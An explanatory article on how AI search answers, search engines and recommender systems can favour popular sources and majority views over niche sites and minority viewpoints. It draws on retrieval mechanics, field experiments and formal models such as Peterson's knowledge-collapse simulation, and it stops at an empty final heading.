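# How AI answers treat niche sources and minority viewpoints

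## How an AI answer is made and where popularity enters

An AI answer is text that a language model writes in reply to a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sometimes answer without looking anything up. AI search systems first fetch web pages, then have a language model write one answer from them, usually with links. The most widely seen example is the AI Overview, a summary that Google places above its organic results, the ordinary ranked list of links. For decades, search engines only ranked pages, and readers decided which to open and whom to trust. An AI answer does part of that choosing for them, because it draws on many texts but includes only a few points. Researchers and publishers now ask whether those points are mostly the widely repeated ones, and whether small websites and uncommon views lose out.

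AI answers already have a very large audience. Google put AI Overviews' monthly users above 2.5 billion in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 29 October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

Google usually shows an AI answer when someone types a full question, but much less often for other searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other queries. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found a far higher overall rate in the United States, 67% in 2025, up from 42% for the same queries in 2024. The mix of queries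 probably explains most of the gap between the two studies. Xu and colleagues' rates imply that only about one in thirteen of their queries was a question, whereas Aral and colleagues drew partly on collections of questions. For questions alone, Aral and colleagues found AI answers 74% of the time in the seven countries where Overviews already ran in 2024. Political topics bring up noticeably fewer AI answers, and Google does not publish its rules for when one appears.

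### From training text to finished answer

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After each guess, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Training makes thousands of these adjustments for a claim that appears in thousands of documents, but only one or two for a claim from a single forum thread.

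Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how much this matters for one kind of knowledge. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked whether the references existed and were relevant, and scored the results from 0 to 1. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the scores roughly followed

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

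where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a model of 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 on a topic with 1.2 million works and 0.15 on a topic with 32. Size helps, but it does not close the gap. The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change (the topic with 1.2 million works) and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (the one with 32).

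The result is a correlation, and the formula leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. It also concerns rare topics, so it does not establish how well models retain rare views about common topics such as climate change. Frequency does not fully determine what a model learns, either. In one test in *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing what models pick up from their training text, the model forgot some facts it had met more than a thousand times and learned some it had met ten times or fewer. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared models trained on the same data and found that most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones. The choice of model therefore matters most for infrequent facts, which are the easiest to lose.

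In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. If raters prefer answers that sound familiar or match what most of them already believe, the model will drift towards such answers. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google describes another kind of reward for AI Mode, the more conversational version of its search. It says it used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to favour statements that are likely to be accurate and that the model's inputs support. A claim from one page could pass that test as easily as a claim from ten if one page counts as support, but Google does not say whether it does. Agreement between pages is also the easiest sign of accuracy to obtain, which gives common claims a second advantage.

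Products differ in whether the system then looks anything up. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries in September 2025 and counted the links that came with each answer. The median was nine for AI Overviews and zero for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could decide whether to search. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers with different bases, one drawn from freshly retrieved pages and the other from what the model learned in training.

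Retrieval is the step in which a system picks the pages or passages that the language model will read. Google's AI features fetch pages with the ordinary ranking systems of Google Search, according to a guide for website owners that the company published in May (Google, 2026). The model also generates several related searches and runs them at the same time, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, somebody asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the extra searches might cover herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. Fan-out brings in more pages, which may be one reason why Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. But all of the extra searches in Google's example are about getting rid of weeds, so a page that argues for leaving clover in the lawn would match none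 of them well.

The ranking systems reward sites that others already know. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists links from prominent websites among the signs of quality. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, PageRank, the link-counting method on which the company was founded, is still one of the core systems. There is also evidence that Google measures popularity more directly. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* reproduces a passage from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case against Google. According to the passage, two exhibits suggest that Google bases popularity on Chrome visit data and the number of links between pages.

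Some of Google's other systems have the opposite effect. They remove near-duplicates, try to rank original reporting above pages that merely cite it, and usually show no more than two top listings from the same site.

Many systems also rank texts by their similarity to the question. They turn the question and each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and they pick the texts closest to the question. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* describes one such Google system, RankEmbed, as very good on common queries and weaker on rare ones. Ranking by similarity is not neutral, because pages that share the question's assumptions tend to use its vocabulary, while pages that reject those assumptions may not.

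Next, the model writes the answer. Suppose it has ten passages about the lawn, of which six recommend herbicide, three recommend pulling the weeds by hand, and one says to keep the clover. A good summary merges passages that agree. But if the summary has room for only two points, it will include herbicide and hand-weeding and leave out the advice to keep the clover, even though the system had found it.

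Models may give repetition too much weight at this stage. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models contested yes-or-no questions together with web passages that contradicted their initial answers. In every model, reworded copies of a single passage reversed the answer more often than distinct passages did (76% of the time against 64% for one version of Gemini 2.5), although it took slightly more copies to do so. Earlier passages also had more influence, so ranking affects both which passages a model sees and how much weight it gives them. The models had to answer yes or no, whereas a paragraph can mention both sides.

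The last step is citation. When six passages support a sentence, the system may link to only one or two, and the sentence itself doesn't determine which. If the links go to the best-known sites, a small site gets no visitors from an answer that its text helped to produce. In May, Google announced updates to how AI Mode and AI Overviews show links, with the stated aim of helping people find original content (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*).

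Google warns in its 2025 document on AI Mode that when the vast majority of material on a topic takes one perspective, responses may reflect that imbalance, just as search results do. However, the guide for website owners says that a unique viewpoint can help a page stand out. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* suggests that users try asking for different opinions, which is useful if they already suspect that other opinions exist.

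### Sources, claims and viewpoints

Concerns about homogenisation can be about a fall in the variety of sources that answers cite, claims they make, or viewpoints they represent. People often confuse these, and each can become less varied while the others stay the same.

An answer about lawns could cite eight gardening sites that all copied their advice from one herbicide maker, and so in substance repeat one claim. Another could cite only a page from a university's gardening service and still represent every view, because that page sets out chemical control, hand-weeding and the case for clover. A third could give a dozen facts about doses, seasons and brands, all from the viewpoint that weeds call for herbicide.

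*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that Baidu's Chinese-language AI overviews displayed multiple references, but the most visible sources were mainly subdomains that Baidu owns. The audit also rightly treats the similarity of two answers and the spread of their sources as separate dimensions, because a count of domains is a poor guide to what an answer's text leaves out.

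A niche source is also different from a minority viewpoint. A niche source is a site or community with a small audience, whatever it publishes. A minority viewpoint is one that a small share of the people or sources addressing a question hold. For example, an obscure gardening blog that repeats the standard herbicide advice is a niche source with a majority view, while a national newspaper that runs a feature on clover lawns is a famous source for a minority view.

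The distinction between niche sources and minority viewpoints matters because ranking acts mainly on sources. Google states that its systems are not designed to analyse the viewpoint or political leaning of a page. Links and visits still affect viewpoints indirectly, to the extent that people who hold a view publish on sites that few others link to. If a prominent outlet has taken up the view, the same signals can move it to the top of the results. Bringing more small sites into AI answers might therefore add only more copies of the majority view. A platform could also represent minority views fairly and still send small sites no readers.

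### A view in one passage out of twenty

An AI answer can miss a minority view even when the system has no bias. Suppose 5% of the relevant passages on a question express a certain view, and the system draws ten passages at random. The chance that none of them expresses it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty passages, the chance is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The system would need to draw 59 passages to have a 95% chance of including the view at least once.

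Real retrieval is not a random draw, and what ranking does to the view's chance at each of the ten or twenty places makes a large difference:

| Chance that any one passage expresses the view | Missing from all 10 | Missing from all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 60% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% |

Ranking by authority moves the view down this table if its supporters write mostly on little-known sites, and up if a few prominent outlets have covered it. Ranking by similarity tends to fill the places with passages that closely resemble one another. If ten passages trace back to four independent texts, the system has in effect made four draws, and the chance of missing the view rises to 0.95 to the power of 4, or 81%. Removing duplicates helps, at least where the system can recognise reworded copies.

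Random draws also have an advantage over ranking, because different people can get different passages. With ten random passages, about 40% of the people who ask would get an answer based on at least one passage with the minority view. With a ranking that returns the same ten passages every time, either all of them would or none would.

Even after a passage is found, the model writing the answer may leave it out. Suppose that ranking halves the chance that each retrieved passage expresses the view, from 5% to 2.5%, and that the model then omits half of the passages that do. Neither step is extreme, but together they lower the chance to 1.25% per passage, and the view is missing from 88% of the answers that draw on ten passages.

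## Popularity bias in search engines and recommender systems

A rare view can drop out of a single AI answer by chance. Popularity can also build on itself over time, because people choose mostly among what a system shows them, and the system then uses their choices to decide what to show next. Researchers studied this loop for about two decades before AI answers became common, both in search engines and in recommender systems, which suggest products, songs or articles to each user, usually based on what other people chose. They disagreed about how strong the loop is, and the reasons they disagreed help show where it may affect AI answers.

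### How a lead grows

Suppose a website has two lawn-care guides, and 60 people have used guide A and 40 have used guide B. The site recommends only the more popular guide. Of the next 100 visitors, half follow the recommendation and the other half split 60/40 as before. Guide A gains 50 users from the first group and 30 from the second, while guide B gains 20. Guide A now has 140 users and guide B has 60, so A's share has risen from 60% to 70%, although nobody's taste has changed and neither guide has improved.

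If this continues, A gets 80 of every 100 new users. Its share rises to 73% after the next hundred and slowly approaches 80%. It doesn't go higher because half of the users ignore the recommendation, and 40% of those choose B.

Guide A deserves more exposure than guide B because more people prefer it, but giving A all of the exposure when only 60% of people prefer it is popularity bias. Only the people who prefer B, 40 in every 100, are worse off. If they follow the recommendation as often as everyone else, 20 of those 40 end up with a guide they would not have chosen, though some of them may find that they like it.

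Researchers usually measure this kind of concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For a set of items,

G = (average difference between the shares of two items) / (2 × average share)

where the average difference covers every possible pair, including each item with itself. The two guides make four pairs, and at shares of 60% and 40% the differences are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Their average is 0.1 and the average share is 0.5, so G is 0.1. At 70% and 30% it is 0.2, and at 80% and 20% it is 0.3. An index of 0 means that all items have equal shares. With two items the highest possible value is 0.5, and with many items it comes close to 1, when one item has nearly everything.

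The index would also be 0.2 if guide B had 70% of the users, because it doesn't measure which item leads. It also depends on what counts as an item, so a hundred equally popular lawn guides score 0 even if they all give the same advice.

### Search engines and little-known pages

In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines systematically favour some sites and types of site over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They saw this as a political problem as well as a technical one, because it would narrow the web's role in society. At the time, many pages were missing from search engines altogether. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality* gives an estimate of 800 million pages on the web, of which no leading search engine indexed more than a fraction. Introna and Nissenbaum called for public oversight of search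 engines and transparency about their algorithms. Granka (2010) found that search had largely developed without either, as a market in which companies competed and users chose.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, tried to measure the effect on individual pages. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared both times. The 20% of pages that started with the most links gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. However, well-linked pages are also easier to find without a search engine, because more links lead to them, so the counts alone don't show how much of the pattern search engines caused.

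To isolate the part that search engines play, Cho and Roy compared two imaginary webs. On one, people find pages only by following links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, meaning the share of web users who like it. On the other, people find pages only through a search engine that ranks by popularity. For this second web they used two regularities from real data, one about how clicks fall with rank and one about how rank depends on popularity:

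visits ∝ rank^(−3/2) and rank ∝ popularity^(−3/2), so visits ∝ popularity^(9/4)

In Cho and Roy's model, if 90% of users like one page and 10% like another, the first gets 9 times as many visits when people find pages by following links and 140 times as many when they use search engines. Search puts new pages at the greatest disadvantage. A page that every visitor likes, but that only one user in 100 million knows at the start, becomes popular within 25 units of time when people follow links and after about 1,650 units, 66 times as long, when they search. With search, the page's popularity jumps almost immediately once people begin to notice it.

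The figure of 66 depends on a strong assumption, which is that everybody gets the same results in the same order. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, checked the prediction against traffic data for 28,164 sites. Most of the sites were a random selection, and about 2,000 were among the most visited on the web. The traffic figures came from people who had installed a browser toolbar made by Alexa, a company that ranked websites by visits. If traffic grows as links to the power γ, the models and the data give the following picture:

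| Source of the exponent | γ | Traffic of a site with ten times as many links |
|---|---|---|
| People only follow links | 1 | 10 times as much |
| People only search, with Fortunato and colleagues' estimates | 1.8 | 63 times as much |
| People only search, with Cho and Roy's estimates | 2.25 | 178 times as much |
| Observed, over part of the range | about 0.8 | 6 times as much |

Well-linked sites got more traffic, but the advantage was smaller than either model predicted. In an earlier version of the work, *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) collected the data twice, two months apart, and found the same pattern both times.

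Fortunato and colleagues' explanation is that people search for many different things, and most queries match only a small part of the web. A page about clover lawns in shady gardens that has few links might come hundredth for the query "lawn care", behind every large gardening site. It might come second for "clover lawn under trees", because only a handful of pages match. The researchers found in search logs that the chance of a click fell roughly as rank^(−1.6), so moving from hundredth place to second would make a click on the page more than 500 times as likely. When they added a realistic spread of queries to the search model, it reproduced the traffic data closely.

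The evidence is limited because visits came from links, bookmarks and emails as well as searches, and toolbar users may differ from other people. The researchers also mention another possible explanation, that good search engines give people less reason to link to sites that are already easy to find. Still, the varied-query explanation is more convincing because its simple model fits the data so well.

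The two teams were partly describing different situations, so both could be right. Cho and Roy say that their assumption of identical results is unrealistic for search as a whole, but they defend it for pages competing over a single query, such as "XML". Fortunato and colleagues looked at traffic from all queries together. Popular pages may become entrenched within one common query while rare queries keep sending people to small sites.

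Varied queries help niche sources more than they help minority viewpoints. A small site about an unusual subject benefits because few other pages match the query, but a minority view on a common question usually competes with thousands of pages that take the majority view. Someone who has heard of clover lawns can search for them by name and will find the small sites that recommend them. Someone who only asks how to get rid of weeds is in the situation that Cho and Roy modelled.

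### Eight copies of a music market

Neither search study could rerun history to see whether the same pages would have come out on top again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close to this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers and young adults. Visitors could listen to as many songs as they liked, rate each one and download it for free.

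A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads served as the measure of a song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who did not know what others had chosen. The researchers randomly divided the remaining participants into eight groups, which they called worlds, and also showed them how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so each of the 48 songs had eight separate chances to become a hit.

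There were two rounds, with about 700 people in each world per round. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much like a page of search results.

In both rounds the Gini index of downloads was higher in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently, and it was higher still in the second round. The most popular songs also differed from world to world, and differed more when songs were listed in order of downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

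The comparison between the two rounds is weaker than the comparison between worlds because the rounds recruited people differently (36% of participants were female in the first and 74% in the second). However, Salganik and Watts (2009) later obtained similar results with a very different pool of participants. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes another experiment of this type, in which distorted popularity information weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success. It also reduced total downloads, so false popularity harmed the market as a whole as well as the songs it displaced.

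The median participant listened to just one song, so most visitors never heard most of the songs. This may help explain why such a small cue had so much influence, since people who intend to try only one or two things have good reason to start with what others picked. The experiment is therefore a better guide to questions people want answered quickly than to questions they research for weeks.

### Recommender systems in theory

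The music website showed everyone in a world the same list, but online shops usually tailor their suggestions to each customer. The most common method is collaborative filtering, which recommends what customers with similar histories bought or viewed. Amazon's list of what buyers of an item also bought is the best-known example. Many people expected this method to help obscure products, because customers with unusual tastes could find them through others who shared those tastes.

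Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed why it might do the opposite. Their basic model has two products, a group of similar customers and a system that recommends whichever product the group has bought more often. If a share p of customers would choose a product without advice, and a share r accept the recommendation, then the product's long-run share is

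p(1 − r) + r if the system keeps recommending it, and p(1 − r) if it does not.

With p = 0.6 and r = 0.5 these are 80% and 30%. In the lawn-care example, guide A's share approaches 80% if A already leads. If the two guides start level, chance may put B ahead after the first few visitors. The system then recommends B, which gains 70% of new users and keeps its lead permanently, although most people prefer A. By Fleder and Hosanagar's formula, this happens about 38% of the time when each guide starts with one user. B can hold such a lead only if more than one visitor in six follows the recommendation. Thus a system that favours popular items does not necessarily favour what the majority prefers.

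Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated a shop with 50 customers and 50 products. Each customer knew about six products at first and could buy only those. A recommendation made the customer aware of a product and also made a purchase more likely. The researchers ran several kinds of recommender and compared the Gini index of sales:

| What the simulated shop recommends | Gini index |
|---|---|
| The least-sold product | 0.45 |
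| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The favourite of similar customers, marked down for its total sales | 0.74 |
| The favourite of similar customers | 0.81 |
| The best-selling product | 0.81 |
| A list of the five best-selling products | 0.85 |

Marking down popular products, an early example of correcting a ranking for popularity, removed most but not all of the increase. A product with few past sales still had little chance of appearing, even if it would have suited a customer well.

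Collaborative filtering concentrates sales compared with no advice at all, but spreads them out somewhat compared with a best-seller list. This could explain why users in the 2000s felt that recommendations had led them to new things while sales in the simulated market became more concentrated.

The strength of the recommendations also mattered, and most of the harm came from persuading customers to buy. When recommendations informed customers about a product without making them more likely to buy it, the Gini index barely changed, rising by 1.4% with ordinary collaborative filtering and falling by 1.4% with the version that gives popular products less weight. Customers also found products closer to their tastes. When recommendations pushed customers strongly, the shop sold more, but customers more often bought something that suited them less than an alternative they already knew.

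### Two field experiments with opposite results

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a test on a large retailer's Canadian website, which had a catalogue of 82,290 products. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly assigned 1,138,238 users to three groups. Most saw no recommendations. About 137,000 saw products that people had bought together with the one on the page, and about 125,000 saw products that people had viewed together with it.

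Both kinds of recommendation raised the Gini index of views and of purchases, and recommendations based on purchases had the larger effect. In the group shown purchase-based recommendations, the most popular subcategory of products took 5.6% of sales, against 2.2% in the group without recommendations. The top five subcategories together took 14.5%, against 10.0%. Within the 16 main product categories, every statistically significant change in overall variety was toward more concentration.

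Buyers who saw recommendations based on purchases bought 5% more items on average. Sales rose for products at every level of popularity, but they rose faster for popular products, so niche products sold more units and still lost market share. A publisher or maker of niche goods might be content to sell more units, unless the shop drops products with a small share.

The variety of each person's purchases did not clearly change, but most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks, so there was little to measure. Where there was more data, individual variety seemed to grow. Among films, customers in the purchase-based group individually bought from a wider range of genres, while their combined purchases became more concentrated, with comedy far in the lead. The system probably led similar customers to explore in the same direction.

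In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues found the reverse on Spotify. Their experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Each user saw ten recommended podcasts. For about half of the users, a neural network chose podcasts it predicted they would follow, based on their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

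In an experiment on Spotify, personalised recommendations raised the average number of podcasts streamed by 28.9%. They also made each person's listening less varied across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. Variety across listeners increased, however, because different people settled into different categories. The effects faded soon after the experiment ended, which suggests that the recommendations changed what people listened to without changing their tastes much.

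Holtz and colleagues suggest that the contrast with the retailer may come from differences in the algorithm, the setting and how each team measured variety. The comparison groups probably matter at least as much, because the retailer's control group saw no recommendations, whereas Spotify's saw lists of popular podcasts. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation would predict this contrast, since personalised recommendations concentrated sales when the alternative was no recommendations and spread them out when the alternative was a best-seller list. The comparison groups cannot explain everything, though, because they do not account for the narrower listening of each person on Spotify.

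### Variety per person and variety across people

Holtz and colleagues use an example with four people and four items to show that the variety each person consumes and the variety across the group can move in opposite directions. Suppose each person at first consumes a different item, and a recommender then leads all of them to consume A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but the group as a whole consumes two instead of four. On Spotify, they found roughly the reverse, with less variety for each person and more across the group.

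| Change | Before | After | Items per person | Items across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone converges | A, B, C, D (one each) | A and B for all four | from 1 to 2 | from 4 to 2 |
| Everyone specialises | A and B for all four | A, B, C, D (one each) | from 2 to 1 | from 2 to 4 |

In the first case, each person rightly feels better informed, but C and D have lost their whole audience, and the Gini index of the four items' shares rises from 0 to 0.5. In the second case, each person consumes a narrower range of items, but every item has an audience, and people who talk to one another can still learn about all four.

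Variety in what each person sees matters more if the concern is that individuals never meet a view that might change their minds, while variety across people matters more if the concern is that a view or a small site will die out for lack of an audience. Surveys that ask users whether a system has shown them anything new can address only the first concern, so a view or a small site could still die out even when the survey results are good.

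### Recommenders built on language models

A chatbot that suggests a novel or a pair of shoes is also a recommender, but it can work from text instead of sales records. Unlike a collaborative filter, it can suggest a book that nobody has bought, as long as somebody has described it. An item's popularity in such a system depends on how much people have written about it rather than how many have bought it. A novel that critics have discussed for decades but few people have read would have an advantage over a self-published bestseller without reviews.

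Language models could be more or less biased toward popular items than older systems. Smith and colleagues found that models recall far fewer references on thinly covered topics, which suggests that they will also know less about obscure products and be less likely to suggest them or describe them correctly. On the other hand, Lee and Hosanagar summarize earlier studies in which recommenders that matched items by attributes such as genre increased the overall variety of sales. A language model does something similar when it compares a request with written descriptions. A request for a quiet novel about beekeeping in the 1950s excludes most bestsellers, just as a specific query does in a search engine.

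A shop can also have its existing system list candidate products and ask a language model to choose among them. Any popularity bias in the list then limits which products the model can consider. The model may add its own bias by choosing famous names from the list.

Salganik and colleagues' experiment offers a template for telling these effects apart. Researchers would ask people to choose among items without seeing how popular they are, then compare each item's share of those choices with its share of the model's recommendations. Counting how often a chatbot names bestsellers is less informative, because many people do want bestsellers. A sound test would also have to repeat each request many times, since a model that names a book in 60% of its replies to an open request gives it much less exposure than one that names it every time.

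### From ranked lists to a single answer

Ranking effects carry over to AI answers most directly. Google's AI features rely on its ordinary search rankings, so popular pages keep whatever advantage they have there. A written answer also cuts off lower-ranked pages more sharply. If clicks fall with rank as in Fortunato and colleagues' logs, results in places 11 to 100 together still get about 14% of the clicks on the first hundred, but an answer that draws only on the top ten leaves those pages out. Query fan-out reduces this effect when a page ranks higher for one of the extra searches.

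Varied queries should still partly protect small sites. When people type long, specific questions into an AI search system, it has a good chance of retrieving a small site on that subject, perhaps a better chance than with short keywords. However, the answer may use the site's text without the user visiting the site, and Fortunato and colleagues measured visits. For common questions on which people disagree, Cho and Roy's assumption that everyone gets the same results seems closer to the truth.

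The feedback loop works differently for AI answers. An online shop can learn from every purchase, and the retailer in Lee and Hosanagar's study updated its recommendations every three days. Someone who reads an AI answer may click on nothing, which leaves no choice to record. Feedback can still occur if people repeat on websites what they have read and later systems retrieve those pages or train on them. That process is slower and harder to observe, and the people writing the pages can disagree with the answer or add to it. The growth from 60% to 70% in a single round of users is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI answers could narrow the range of sources or viewpoints.

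AI answers may influence each reader more than search engines and recommender systems do. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, sales concentration came mainly from recommendations that pushed customers toward products as well as informing them. In the music market, participants could see all 48 songs, but the order and download counts still changed what they chose. Someone who reads a single AI answer may see only two options, without any sign that others exist. The comparison isn't exact, because adopting a belief about medicine or politics can involve much more thought than downloading a free song.

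If most people now get answers from a few AI systems that draw on much the same web pages, a way of framing a question that gains an early lead by chance could also spread much more widely. Each of the eight music worlds had its own hits, so a listener who moved between them would have heard a wider range of successful songs than any one world offered. People who used many different search engines, newspapers and forums were in a similar position. Giving different users different answers would counteract the spread of a single framing, as would systems that draw on separate collections of sources.

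As with the field experiments, any comparison depends on what the AI answer replaces. Suppose four people with the same question used to open four different links, and now all read one answer that presents two views. Each person may see more views than before, while the group as a whole may see fewer. If all four used to read only the top result, the same answer could increase variety both for each person and for the group. Claims that AI answers narrow or broaden what people read therefore need evidence of what the same people, or similar people, would otherwise have read.

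A final difference is that a source can be mistaken, whereas someone who downloads a less popular song is not. If 90% of sources give one date for a treaty, the others are probably wrong, and an answer is better for omitting their date. Most contested questions involve both factual claims that evidence can settle and judgements that it cannot. A high Gini index across the sources or claims in AI answers is therefore a sign of concentration, but it is evidence of bias only when one also knows how the views are distributed and how well the evidence supports each of them.

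## Formal models and simulations of narrowing knowledge

Agreement among many sources justifies leaving out a rival factual claim only if the sources reached their conclusions independently. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they copied one another or all relied on the same AI system. Mathematicians worked out this difference long before the web. Researchers have since modeled what could happen to public knowledge if people or AI systems draw too heavily on what is already common.

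### When agreement is evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns a group of judges who independently answer a question with two possible answers. If every judge has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single judge. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

Suppose websites disagree about which of two years a treaty was signed in, and each site is right 60% of the time. Nine independent sites have a correct majority if at least five are right, and the probability of that is

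Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k) ≈ 0.733

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of nine. With 99 independent sites, the figure is about 98%. Copying removes most or all of the gain:

| How nine sites got their answer | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each worked it out independently | 73% |
| Three worked it out, and each had two copiers | 65% |
| One worked it out, and eight copied it | 60% |

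The theorem also implies that a majority of sites is less accurate than a single site when each site is more likely to be wrong than right. If a misconception is so common that each site is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine independent sites is right 27% of the time.

Copying can even make the minority claim more likely to be right. Suppose six sites give one year and three give another, and the two years were equally likely to begin with. Each independent site multiplies the odds in favour of its year by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If all nine are independent, the majority has a net lead of three sites, so its odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and its year has a 77% probability of being right. If the six sites all copied one page, they count as one site against three, and the minority's year has a 69% probability of being right. A system that counts pages would choose the less likely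 year. Language models may do so too, given how strongly reworded copies influenced them in Naphade's test.

None of this applies to questions without a right answer. If 60% of gardeners prefer a lawn without clover, asking more gardeners gives a better estimate of that share but no reason to leave out what the other 40% prefer.

### When popularity picks out quality

Online popularity usually reflects a mix of independent judgement and copying. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) simulated this mixture in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, using a million successive choices among items of varying quality. For a share β of the choices, the chance of picking an item was proportional to rank^(−α), where rank is the item's place in the popularity list. For the rest, the chance was proportional to the item's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

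The average quality of the chosen items is about 0.67 when nobody follows popularity, because people still pick mediocre items fairly often. It falls to 0.5 when everybody does, no better than picking at random, because luck decides which items take the lead. Quality is highest when about 40% of choices follow popularity and α is 1, which makes the top item ten times as likely to be picked as the tenth. When α is much smaller, popularity hardly distinguishes good items from bad ones, and following it only lowers quality. When α is larger, the popularity ranking settles before enough people have judged the items for themselves, so the best share of popularity-based choices is lower.

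In Fortunato and colleagues' search logs, clicks fell with rank at an exponent of about 1.6, which is steeper than this optimum. An AI answer that names only one or two options probably concentrates attention even more, so it would need to rely less on popularity than a ranked list does.

The simulation by Nematzadeh and colleagues is of limited use for studying minority views because it defines quality as the chance that somebody picks an item without knowing how popular it is. By that definition, a clover lawn that one gardener in ten would choose has low quality, however good the case for it. The simulation therefore tests how well popularity reflects what most people would choose anyway. Even by that standard, popularity bias always made the popularity ranking match the quality ranking less closely, though only slightly when the bias was small.

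### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models what happens when people can choose between a cheap, narrow source of knowledge and an expensive, broad one. Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they think is worth seeking. This description follows the April 2024 preprint. The paper appeared in *AI and Society* in January 2025, according to its preprint record.

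A bell-shaped curve represents everything there is to know about a subject, with common knowledge near the centre and rare or eccentric knowledge in the tails. Public knowledge is a second curve, which people build from samples of the first. In every round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve (like reading a book), pay less for an AI sample (like reading a two-paragraph summary), or do nothing.

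AI samples always fall within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. This excludes 45% of a normal distribution, which is far more than a few eccentric ideas.

People who take a sample earn a reward that depends on how far it moves public knowledge toward the truth. If the distance between the two curves falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward is 0.1, multiplied by a personal factor that makes some people keener to learn than others. When public knowledge neglects the tails, a sample from the tails moves it further, so people have more reason to pay full price, which can correct the neglect. However, people don't know the reward in advance. They estimate it from the previous round's rewards, moving their old estimate 5% of the way toward each new observation.

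Public knowledge is then a smoothed curve through the 100 most recent samples, with AI samples and full samples counted equally. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and treats the current public curve as the truth. If that curve is too narrow, even the new generation's full samples are drawn from it, and the AI's cut-off moves inward too.

Peterson measures the gap between the curves with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap at all. The last column of the table makes the distances easier to picture by treating both curves as normal curves with the same centre:

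| Price of an AI sample | Distance from the truth after nine generations | Equivalent width of the public curve |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 | 83% of the true width |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 | 64% |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 | 41% |

With a 20% discount, public knowledge ends up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. The preprint gives a ratio of 3.2 for the 50% discount, but the distances it reports imply more than 4. In both cases, the main reason is that beliefs become too narrow. The public in this model loses knowledge of rare matters but does not come to believe more falsehoods about common ones.

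### Which assumptions drive the result

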